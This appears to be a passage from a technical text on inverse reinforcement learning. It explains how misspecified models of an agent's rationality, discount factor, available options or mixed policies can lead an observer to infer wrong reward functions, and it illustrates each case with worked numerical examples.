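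In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues kept the planner separate from the reward function and tried to learn the planner. They trained a neural network to take an environment and a reward function and return the agent's policy, errors included. Because any reward function could fit the agent's behaviour if the planner were unconstrained, they assumed that the agent makes the same kinds of errors in every task, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the other, the agent is assumed to be close to optimal, so the network is first trained to imitate an optimal planner, and the observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

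In simulations with biased agents, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. The gain was modest, and smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network approximation. Better networks might reduce this loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions. Tasks with known rewards can separate the planner from the rewards only if the agent makes the same errors on the tasks the observer cares about. For example, a mouse that plans carelessly when looking for crumbs may plan much better when there is a cat in the maze.

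## What if the assumed model of the agent is slightly wrong?

A mouse that plans carefully around cats but carelessly around crumbs doesn't fit any model that assumes its errors are the same everywhere. Other behavioural models have gaps too, and nobody expects a perfect model of a mouse or a person. If a nearly correct model always gave a nearly correct reward function, every advance in psychology would make inferred goals more reliable. Otherwise, an observer with a good model could still be badly wrong about the agent's goals.

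Skalse and Abate prove that some tiny errors in the standard models of the agent can lead to completely wrong reward functions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward function shrinks as the model improves. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and different measures of error.

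### What counts as robust

Suppose the observer assumes a planner $f$, but the agent's actual planner is $g$. The observer sees the policy that $g$ produces from the true reward function $R^*$, and infers a reward function $\hat R$ that would produce the same policy under $f$:

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if every $\hat R$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. "Equivalent" may mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same policy order.

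They add two conditions. First, $f$ must be able to explain every policy that $g$ produces, since it is unclear what an algorithm would infer from behaviour that its model rules out. Second, when $f$ is the correct model, it must lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one. Otherwise a poor model could pass the test only because the agent happened never to produce the behaviour that the model misinterprets.

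### Errors that do no harm

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality always concludes that the most frequent action in a state is the best one. Theorem 56 follows from this. The observer recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the agent's most frequent actions are the optimal ones in every state. (The theorem also requires the agent to take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate think many reasonable algorithms could do without this.)

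An observer can correctly infer which action is best even when its model of the agent is quite wrong. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the agent takes the best action 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The agent isn't Boltzmann-rational, because it takes C as often as B. An observer that assumes a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ still infers that A is best, by $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ over each alternative, but it also infers that B and C are equally good. If A becomes unavailable, an assistant relying on this inference may choose C and get 0 instead of 9.

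The conditions are much stricter if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. By Theorem 57, the agent must be Boltzmann-rational, and the observer may be wrong only about $\beta$. A wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The true $\beta$ may depend on the agent's reward function, but it must be the same in every state.

A person who is alert in the morning and tired in the evening breaks this last condition. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one in the morning and 2 more in the evening, and the person's $\beta$ is 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ throughout infers gaps of 2 and 1. The observer still identifies the better option each time, as Theorem 56 implies, but wrongly concludes that the morning choice matters more. An assistant relying on these estimates that could get only one choice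 right would pick the morning's, gaining 1 when it could have gained 2.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting $\beta$ vary from state to state and inferring it together with the rewards. In Lerner's formula, a state's $\beta$ and its reward appear only as a product, so one person's behaviour can't separate them. Lerner therefore proposes comparing several people who are assumed to share a goal but find different situations difficult. Lerner reports only preliminary results, so we don't yet know how well this works.

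The maximal causal entropy model has the same limits. By Theorem 59, it preserves the policy order if the observer is wrong only about the weight of the entropy bonus. The maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann models look similar, but they aren't robust to each other. For example, if a mouse favours the door with more exits, a Boltzmann observer would think that door is better even when it is slightly worse.

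There is a general reason to expect other models to be robust to errors of scale. Skalse and Abate prove (Proposition 61) that a continuous model that ignored the scale of the rewards would return the same policy for every reward function. If we shrink two agents' rewards towards zero, continuity makes their policies converge. But a model that ignored scale would keep each agent's policy fixed as the rewards shrank, so the two policies must have been the same from the start. A useful continuous model therefore has to depend on scale, and scale never affects the policy order.

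The optimality model isn't robust to any error (Theorem 58). In all but the simplest environment, it doesn't determine how policies rank, even when it is correct. An observer using it can recover the optimal policies if the agent is equally likely to choose each of the best actions. An agent with any other planner will, for some reward function, either do something that the model rules out or lead the observer to infer the wrong optimal policies.

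### How temptation reverses a preference

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between A and B, and A is truly better by 0.41. When the person has to choose, temptation adds 0.81 to the appeal of B. With $\beta = 1$, the person therefore takes B 60% of the time. A Boltzmann observer who doesn't know about the temptation infers

$$Q(B) - Q(A) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 = 0.41,$$

which is the right size but the wrong way round.

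More data make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. With six choices of B and four of A, "B is better by 0.41" is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as likely as the truth, "A is better by 0.41". After 100 choices in the same proportions it is about 3,300 times as likely, and after 1,000 choices about $10^{35}$ times. The observer can't detect the error from the record, because the inferred reward function predicts exactly the frequencies in it. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, since the observer infers that B is better for any positive value.

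If the temptation were weaker and added only 0.3 to the appeal of B, the person would take B 47% of the time. The observer would then infer that A is better by 0.11. This underestimates the gap, but an assistant relying on it would still make the right choice. If the temptation were strong enough that the person took B more often than A, the observer would infer that B is better. Theorem 56 describes this boundary.

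### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

The observer may also be wrong about how patient the agent is. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb worth 5 now or reach cheese worth 10 in ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cheese is worth only 3.5 to the mouse at the start, so with $\beta = 1$ it eats the crumb 82% of the time. An observer who knows what the crumb is worth concludes that the cheese is worth 5.8 if they assume $\gamma = 0.95$, and 9.0 if they assume $\gamma = 0.91$. In this case, a smaller error in the discount factor leads to a smaller error in the reward.

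If any reward function is possible, some will lead the observer to the wrong optimal policies when the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove this (Theorem 63) for every model that potential shaping doesn't affect, including the three standard ones, in any environment where the agent's actions can affect the next state.

The cause is again shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies at only one discount factor. If the mouse's discount factor is 0.9, two reward functions that differ by shaping at 0.9 lead the observer to the same conclusion. If their optimal policies differ at 0.91 and we judge the result there, the conclusion must be wrong for at least one of them. Judging the result at 0.9 doesn't help if the observer assumes 0.91, because the observer then can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by shaping at 0.91, and their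 optimal policies may differ at 0.9.

Theorem 62 gives the corresponding result for transition probabilities. If the observer is slightly wrong about how slippery the floor is, moving reward between a successful step and a slip causes the same problem. These errors can also be large. Theorems 73 and 74 show that the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means they rank policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in reverse. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 a very large distance because the two reward functions are then almost unrelated.

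The observer can rule out some of these cases by considering fewer reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be shifted between a successful step and a slip. If only a single transition brings a reward, no two candidates differ by shaping. These restrictions help only if the agent's reward satisfies them, and even then some errors can do harm. A Boltzmann observer's error about the transitions still preserves the whole policy order only if it has the same effect on behaviour as a different $\beta$.

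### When the policy is almost right

A slight error can also be defined by its effect on behaviour. Skalse and Abate call one planner a small perturbation of another if the two produce similar policies under every reward function. This definition covers biases that barely change what an agent does. It also covers sampling error, because an observer with a finite record of behaviour can only estimate the agent's policy.

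A model is robust to such perturbations exactly when very different reward functions always produce noticeably different policies (Theorem 71). No continuous model has this property if we measure the difference between reward functions by STARC distance (Theorem 72). For example, an agent with $\beta = 1$ that values A at 0.01 more than B takes A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. The policies are almost identical, but the reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1.

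These agents barely care which action they take, and Skalse and Abate accept that such reward functions may be rare. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't solve the problem, though (Theorem 84). We can add 100 to every reward without changing either agent's behaviour, so that one agent values A at 100.01 and B at 100, while the other values A at 100 and B at 100.01. To exclude this example, the observer would have to assume a minimum gap between good and bad policies.

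This result is less alarming than it looks because STARC distance doesn't measure how much is at stake. A reversed preference between nearly equal options counts the same as any other reversal. In this example, an assistant that acts on the wrong conclusion loses only 0.01 per choice.

Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which planners keep the STARC distance below a chosen limit. For instance, a Boltzmann observer stays within a limit of 0.1 if the agent behaves like a Boltzmann agent with a slightly distorted reward function. The distortion may be up to about 20% of the size of the reward function, measured after removing shaping and redistribution, and changes that preserve the policy order don't count towards it. The temptation example is far outside this limit, because the tempted person behaves like a Boltzmann agent whose reward function favours B, the reverse of the true one.

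### When better models give better rewards

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function with a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a destination. The observer chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

It measures the model error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average, over the person's actual choices, of the logarithm of each choice's true probability divided by the probability that the model gives it. In the temptation example, a Boltzmann model with the true rewards predicts that the person will take B 40% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The divergence is

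$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.081.$$

Their first result is pessimistic. If actions are continuous, then for any finite record and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose reward parameters are very far from the inferred ones (Theorem 2). In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1. Goals near 0 favour low numbers and goals near 1 favour high numbers. The observer sees the person choose 1 and infers a goal near 1. In fact the person's goal is near 0, but they are a billion times more likely to choose numbers in a tiny interval around 1 than the model predicts for that goal. If the interval is narrow enough, the person rarely chooses from it, so the model error is tiny on average.

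This person has a bias at exactly the point the observer happened to record. For a longer record, the proof constructs a person with a bias at every recorded action and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

They then prove a more optimistic result under two assumptions. The first is that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguities from shaping and redistribution. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the fit to any choice gets worse at an increasing rate as the parameters move away from their best values. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them prefer vanilla. Under these assumptions (Theorem 3),

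$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the model error averaged over the states that the person visits, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens. Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the squared reward error.

The last step of the published proof is faulty. It averages over choices the person makes under the true parameters, but treats the result as a divergence under the inferred ones. With unlimited data, a simpler argument gives the same bound. Under the true parameters, the model's predictions fall short of perfect ones by $D$, so the best-fitting parameters can improve on the true ones by at most $D$. Since the fit worsens by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters, the squared distance between them and the true ones is at most $2D/c$.

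Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple environments. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is optimal if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the person goes up, both ranges fit equally well, so a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

Their bounds for specific biases are also loose. They show that the model error from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their bound on the divergence is 8.9, about 110 times the divergence in the temptation example. Such a bound guarantees that the error eventually disappears as the model improves, but it is little help in estimating the error for a typical model.

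### Tests with simulated and human behaviour

The experiments suggest the error is often small in practice. In one set, simulated agents crossed a grid with lava, a goal of unknown value, and a closer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed noisy, unbiased planning. On all three maps, a small model error led to a small error in the inferred value of the goal.

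In the second set, the agents played the game Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. Some agents were wrong about the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to play. The results were similar.

Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a neural network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They then tested observer models ranging from one that assumed near-optimal play to one that matched the human policy exactly. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately it located the landing pad.

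This is encouraging, but the test favoured the theory. The observer had to infer only one number. Each improved model also mixed near-optimal play with the true human policy, so every change brought the whole model closer to that policy. Researchers who add one known bias to a model don't have the true policy to mix in, and they may leave out other biases.

### Why both results can hold

The temptation example satisfies the optimistic bound but still leads to the wrong choice. If we know the gap between A and B is between −1 and 1, then $c$ is 0.197. The bound allows an error of up to 0.91 in the inferred gap. The actual error is 0.81, which is enough to reverse the preference because the true gap is only 0.41.

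The observer could improve the model gradually by allowing for more of the temptation. If the model includes 0.3 of the 0.81, the observer infers that B is better by 0.11. If it includes 0.5, the observer infers that A is better by 0.09. The reward estimate improves with every step, as Hong and colleagues predict, but an assistant that acts on the estimate keeps choosing B until the model accounts for half of the temptation, and then switches to A.

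The two papers also measure different things. The two nearly indifferent agents have very similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues avoid judging reward functions by how well they work in new environments, because some environments would amplify even a small error. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function, including pairs that differ only by shaping, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique set of parameters.

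How accurate the model of the agent needs to be depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward function. A model that is good enough to estimate a few well-defined quantities in a familiar environment may not be good enough for choosing between options that are close in value, or for using the reward function in a new environment.

### Misjudging how careful someone is

Experiments have found that a wrong $\beta$ can do real damage, although Theorem 57 implies that it is harmless. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied three ways of learning what a person wants: watching demonstrations, asking the person to compare two routes, and letting the person stop a robot partway through its route. Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 for every kind of feedback, even though comparing two routes may be much easier than demonstrating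 a good one.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from feedback on tasks with known rewards, then used this estimate to infer unknown rewards. In simulations, this gave much lower regret than assuming $\beta = 1$ when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating $\beta$, which makes an observer treat slips as deliberate choices, was worse than underestimating it.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, whereas in these tests the observer had only five pieces of feedback for each inference. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better than B by 1 and a 20% chance that B is better by 1, and then sees the person take B once. The probability that A is better falls to 71% if the observer assumes $\beta = 0.5$, but to 35% if it assumes $\beta = 2$, so a single slip is enough to change the observer's mind. A Boltzmann-rational person who prefers A takes A more often than B,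 so with unlimited data the observer reaches the right answer whichever positive $\beta$ it assumes.

The theorem also lets the observer rescale the inferred rewards, which isn't possible if the observer already knows one of them. Suppose a mouse with $\beta = 1$ values cheese at 3 and a crumb at 1, and the observer knows the value of the crumb. If the observer assumes $\beta = 4$, the inferred value of the cheese is only 1.5. The observer then wrongly concludes that two crumbs are better than one piece of cheese.

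An observer who combines several kinds of feedback can also go wrong by assuming the same $\beta$ for all of them. In one simulation, $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. An observer who assumes 1 for all three trusts the demonstrations too much and the comparisons too little, and no other single value would correct both errors. Wrong values also affect which questions the observer asks. Using the right $\beta$ to choose questions was particularly important in this simulation, so underestimating $\beta$ isn't always safe.

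The most informative kind of feedback also depends on $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was very noisy, even if $\beta$ was the same for both. A very noisy person choosing from all possible routes often demonstrates one that gives little information about the goal, whereas the observer can choose two routes that will be useful to compare.

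Estimating $\beta$ can help even when the errors aren't Boltzmann noise. If the observer already knows that A is better and calibrates $\beta$ on choices like those in the temptation example, the best-fitting value is zero. The observer therefore ignores the person's choices between A and B, which is much better than trusting them. In the simulations, estimating $\beta$ reduced regret when the agent was short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help when the agent was too optimistic or pessimistic. Knowing the agent's exact bias often worked much better than estimating $\beta$.

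The Boltzmann model predicted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted agents well, but it did so under almost any reward function, so the observer couldn't tell which one was right.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating $\beta$ improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose between the two. The sample was small. The method also needs people to pursue a goal that the researchers give them, and such calibration tasks may be hard to find for the goals that people care about most.

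### Options the agent never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose someone orders soup every day because the restaurant has run out of steak, but the observer thinks steak is available. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the person values steak at 1 more than soup or 1 less. With $\beta = 1$, after ten orders of soup the observer considers a preference for soup about 22,000 times as likely as a preference for steak. Each further order makes the observer more confident of this, even though the person may prefer steak.

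The opposite mistake does less damage under the Boltzmann model. If the observer doesn't know about an option the person had but didn't choose, the relative frequencies of the other options stay the same. The observer learns nothing about the missing option but still ranks the others correctly.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, *Choice set misspecification in reward inference*, which shows that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Demonstrations are especially vulnerable to these mistakes because the observer has to guess which alternatives the person knew about and could have carried out. In a comparison, the observer presents both options, so they know what the person was choosing between.

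## What if the behaviour comes from a mixture of policies?

Even an observer who models each agent correctly can infer the wrong goal if the record combines several agents, or one agent whose goal changed over time. Suppose a camera films a colony of unmarked mice in a maze. Half of them look for cheese and half look for a warm corner. An observer who treats the film as the record of one mouse will conclude that it wants both, although no mouse does.

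### Three processes with the same frequencies

Suppose the maze has two junctions, and both passages from the first lead to the second. Across all runs, mice turn left half the time at each junction. A mouse may *randomise at each step*, choosing left or right with equal probability. It may instead *pick one policy at random at the start* of each run, either "always left" or "always right", and follow it throughout. Or it may start with one of these policies and *switch during the run*, say with a 20% chance between the junctions.

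| Process | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising at each step | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One policy per run | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Switching during a run | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The processes differ only in how the two turns in a run are correlated. An observer who counts left turns separately at each junction gets 50% for every process, so they can't tell the processes apart.

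### Why visit frequencies hide a mixture

The same thing happens in any environment. Suppose each run follows policy $\pi_k$ with probability $w_k$. At every time step, the probability of finding the agent in state $s$ taking action $a$ is the weighted average of the probabilities under the separate policies. Discounting and adding up the time steps preserves the average, so the occupancy measure of the mixture is

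$$\eta^{\text{mix}}(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, \eta^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

A single policy can produce exactly these occupancies. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe all the occupancies that are possible in an environment by one balance condition. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_a \eta(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \eta(s',a'),$$

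where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. In words, the visits to a square equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The condition is linear, so if several occupancy measures satisfy it, their weighted average does too. Dividing the average by the total visits to each state gives the matching policy:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\eta^{\text{mix}}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \eta^{\text{mix}}(s,a')}.$$

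In the two-junction maze, $\bar\pi$ is the policy of a mouse that tosses a coin. In a larger maze, $\bar\pi$ gives the most weight in each place to the mice that go there most often, so a few mice that spend all day in one wing can dominate the inferred behaviour there. The argument also covers an agent that switches policies during a run, because the balance condition holds however the agent chooses its actions.

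Any method that uses only visit frequencies therefore gives the same answer for a mixture as for the matching policy. This includes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in its original form, which matches average feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. Their guarantee that the learner performs as well as the expert is also less useful for a mixture, because it applies to any one reward function and the members of a mixture have different ones. For example, if the cheese is at the end of the left-left route, a cheese-seeking mouse that always turns left gets it in every run, while a learner that copies the pooled frequencies by tossing coins gets it in a quarter of them.

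### An optimal mixture needs optimal parts

Under the optimality model, treating a mixture as one agent removes most of the possible goals. Since expected return is linear in the occupancies, the return of the mixture is the average return of its components:

$$J(\text{mix}) = \sum_k w_k\, J(\pi_k) \le \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

A mixture's expected return is a weighted average of its components' expected returns, so it can equal the maximum only if every component's does. A reward function therefore makes the mixture optimal only if it makes every component optimal, and the mixture's feasible reward set is the intersection of the components' sets.

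An observer who treats the 70/20/10 record as the work of one optimal agent must conclude, as before, that the agent is indifferent. If the record comes from three groups who each always take their favourite action, this conclusion is wrong about everybody. The colony of mice leaves slightly more room, because a reward function that values the cheese and the warm corner equally, and everything else less, may make both groups optimal. If the groups between them take every action in every state, only trivial reward functions, such as a constant one, remain. (Kim and colleagues' own demonstrators share one goal but differ in skill, so combining the constraints helps them.)

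When only trivial reward functions fit the behaviour, the observer at least has a reason to doubt that it came from a single optimal agent, but an observer using the Boltzmann model gets no such warning.

### A perfect fit to nobody's goal

For any policy that gives every action some probability, some reward function makes it exactly Boltzmann-rational. To construct one, we can set each action value to $\ln \bar\pi(a \mid s)/\beta$ and subtract the discounted value of what follows:

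$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\ln \bar\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \ln \bar\pi(a' \mid s')\Big].$$

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same calculation to quickly infer rewards from choice frequencies. The calculation can be applied just as easily to the pooled frequencies of a mixture, but the result may be a goal that none of the component policies has.

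Suppose two equally large groups choose among A, B and C, and everyone is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. The first group likes A best, the second likes B best, and C is a close second for both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first group | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward, second group | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Choices, first group | 70.5% | 3.5% | 25.9% |
| Choices, second group | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
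| Pooled choices | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Reward inferred from pooled choices, relative to C | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average true reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

An observer who sees only the pooled choices infers that C is the worst of the three, although its average reward is the highest. As in the temptation example, a longer record makes the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. An assistant that must pick one action for everybody would pick A or B, giving an average reward of 1.5 per person instead of the 2 from C.

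The error occurs because the exponential in the Boltzmann formula makes each group choose its favourite far more often than a close second. C has the highest average reward whenever it is worth more than 1.5 to both groups, but it gets the fewest pooled choices until it is worth about 2.36. Between those values, the observer ranks C last when it should rank first. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't correct this ranking. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless applies only to a single Boltzmann-rational agent.

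### Hidden context and comparisons

The result also depends on how the observer asks people to choose. If the same people, with the same errors, compare two actions at a time, members of the first group choose C over A 27% of the time and members of the second do so 88% of the time, which averages 57.5%. By symmetry, people also choose C over B 57.5% of the time, and they choose A and B equally often when comparing those two. An observer who fits one reward function to these comparisons would correctly rank C first.

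*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what such a fit does in general. It uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but that the observer's model leaves out, such as who is answering, the day of the week, the instructions they received or the noise in their judgement. Its Theorem 3.1 shows that if every pair comes up equally often, the fitted reward function ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, the average probability that an alternative beats another one. Here C averages 57.5% against its rivals, and A and B each average 46%.

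Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people may gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, as they can under many other voting rules. In the example, if members of the first group chose A over C every time instead of 73% of the time, A's average would rise to 53% and C's would fall to 51%, putting A first.

The rule can also ignore a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward from seeing it, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 20. Showing it raises the average reward by 3.2, but 80% of the answers are against it. If the low-income students gained only 2, showing it would lower the average by 0.4, but the answers would be the same. Comparisons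 show which alternative each person prefers but not by how much, and by Theorem 3.4, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average rewards from them, even with unlimited data.

The fit does give the right order in one case. If the hidden context adds independent noise to each alternative, drawn from the same reasonably regular distribution, Borda count and average reward rank the alternatives the same way (Theorem 3.2). Slips of attention may be roughly like this, but differences in taste usually aren't, since they affect some alternatives much more than others.

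Siththaranjan and colleagues look for signs of hidden context by estimating a range of scores for each alternative instead of one score. They then calculate $r^2$, the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the alternatives. They tested this on comparisons between chatbot responses, where raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop is a sign of the mixture, but a single low value doesn't show that raters had different goals, because ordinary noise lowers $r^2$ too. A second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone.

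Even an imperfect detector can be useful. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, models fitted to the combined data in the ordinary way preferred a harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for models fitted only to the harmlessness data. In the second version, ranking responses by the low end of their estimated range reduced the 25% figure to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

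### What repeated choices reveal

An observer who knows which choices came from the same agent has much better evidence. In the 70/20/10 record, two choices by one noisy agent agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54.$$

If instead each member of the population sticks to one action of its own, any two of its choices agree. The pooled action frequencies are identical in both cases, but repeated choices from a few identifiable members would be enough to tell the cases apart.

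Observing repeated choices helps with noisy groups too. In the example with two groups, a person's two choices agree 57% of the time, compared with 34% for a single agent with the pooled frequencies. Of people who choose A first, 67% choose A again, 26% choose C and only 7% choose B. Those who choose B first show the same pattern with A and B exchanged. This corrects the error about C, because an observer can now see that C is nearly everyone's second-favourite option.

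Two choices per person don't always determine the mixture, though. Suppose people choose between A and B, and consider two populations:

- Half the people take A 30% of the time, and the other half take it 70% of the time.
- 80% of the people take A 40% of the time, and the other 20% take it 90% of the time.

In both populations, 29% of people choose A twice, 29% choose B twice and 42% choose each once, but their goals differ. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, half of the first population prefers A by 0.85 and half prefers B by 0.85. In the second, a large majority mildly prefers B, by 0.41, and a minority strongly prefers A, by 2.2. A third choice would distinguish the populations, but the observer would need thousands of people to see the difference reliably, because 18.5% of the first population choose A three times and 19.7% of the second do.

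Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, give general conditions under which repeated choices determine a mixture. They study economic panel data, which follow the same people over several periods, and assume a finite number of types. They want to recover each type's share and choice probabilities without assuming a formula for those probabilities. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how many periods the data cover, how many values the observed circumstances can take, and how differently the types respond when circumstances change.

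In a simple case where the environment responds to every type in the same way, three periods are enough to separate the types, as long as the circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond differently enough. With the mice, the circumstance might be the distance to the cheese. Moving the cheese further away changes the behaviour of the cheese-seekers but hardly affects the warmth-seekers, so each distance gives the observer another set of frequencies to separate them with.

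Habits complicate the inference, since an agent may repeat a choice only because it made that choice last time. If we see only two runs, a mouse that follows its own scent looks like one with a fixed preference. Longer records can help, because the order of past turns makes no difference for a mouse with a fixed preference, while the last turn matters more for one that follows its scent. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that about six periods can be enough when choices depend on the previous period in a way that doesn't change over time.

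Sometimes the observer sees each individual only once. Kitamura and Laage (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures*, prove that variation in observed circumstances can then replace repeated observations of each individual, under assumptions that they consider plausible in economics. With either kind of data, these results recover only the policy of each type. To infer a type's goal from its policy, the observer still needs a behavioural model for that type, and every ambiguity that arises with a single agent remains.

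The ambiguity between $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards matters especially for mixtures. Choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so the observer can't put the two groups' rewards on a common scale. Tripling the first group's rewards and dividing their $\beta$ by three would leave their choices unchanged, but the average rewards would become 4.5 for A, 4 for C and 1.5 for B. A would then be the best option if everybody had to be given the same one. Even an observer who has separated the groups perfectly, and so knows what each person likes best, may not know which option is best on average.

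### Estimating the components

To separate a mixture in practice, the observer has to solve two problems that depend on each other. Sorting the runs by goal would be easy if the goals were known, and inferring the goals would be ordinary inverse reinforcement learning if the runs came already sorted. *Expectation-maximisation* alternates between the two. Babes and colleagues applied it to inverse reinforcement learning in 2011, assuming that each run has one goal and that the observer knows how many goals there are:

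1. Start with a guess at the reward function and share of each group, and compute the policy for each reward function.
2. For each run, calculate the probability that it belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's share times the probability of the run's actions under the group's policy.
3. Set each group's share to its average probability over all runs. Then infer each reward function again, counting each run in proportion to the probability that it belongs to that group.
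4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

In the worked example, a run consisting of a single choice, A, has a 95% probability of belonging to the first group. The run A, A, C, A is about 8,100 times as likely under the first group's policy as under the second's. The C doesn't affect this ratio because both groups choose C equally often. If every run contained only one choice, the procedure's answer would depend on the starting guess, because many mixtures fit the pooled frequencies. Even with long runs, the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so researchers often repeat it from several starting points.

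According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a 2020 study applied the idea to people, dividing students into types based on records of their behaviour while learning. That study described each situation by 17 discrete features, and most methods of this kind don't extend to large continuous environments.

When the number of goals is unknown, an observer can use a *nonparametric prior*, which allows the number to grow with the data. Choi and Kim did this in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a standard prior of this type. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with neural networks that can represent complicated reward functions. Their version uses the Chinese restaurant process, named after the image of customers who tend to join tables where many people already sit. With $M$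 runs in total, the prior probability that a given run belongs to an existing group with $M_k$ other runs, or to a new group, is

$$\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

Suppose we have sorted ten runs into groups of six and four, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ (not the weight of an entropy bonus) is 1. An eleventh run has prior probabilities of 6/11 and 4/11 of joining the existing groups and 1/11 of starting a new one. The algorithm multiplies these by how well each group's policy explains the run, draws a group in proportion to the results, and updates the reward functions. It goes through all the runs many times and deletes any group that becomes empty.

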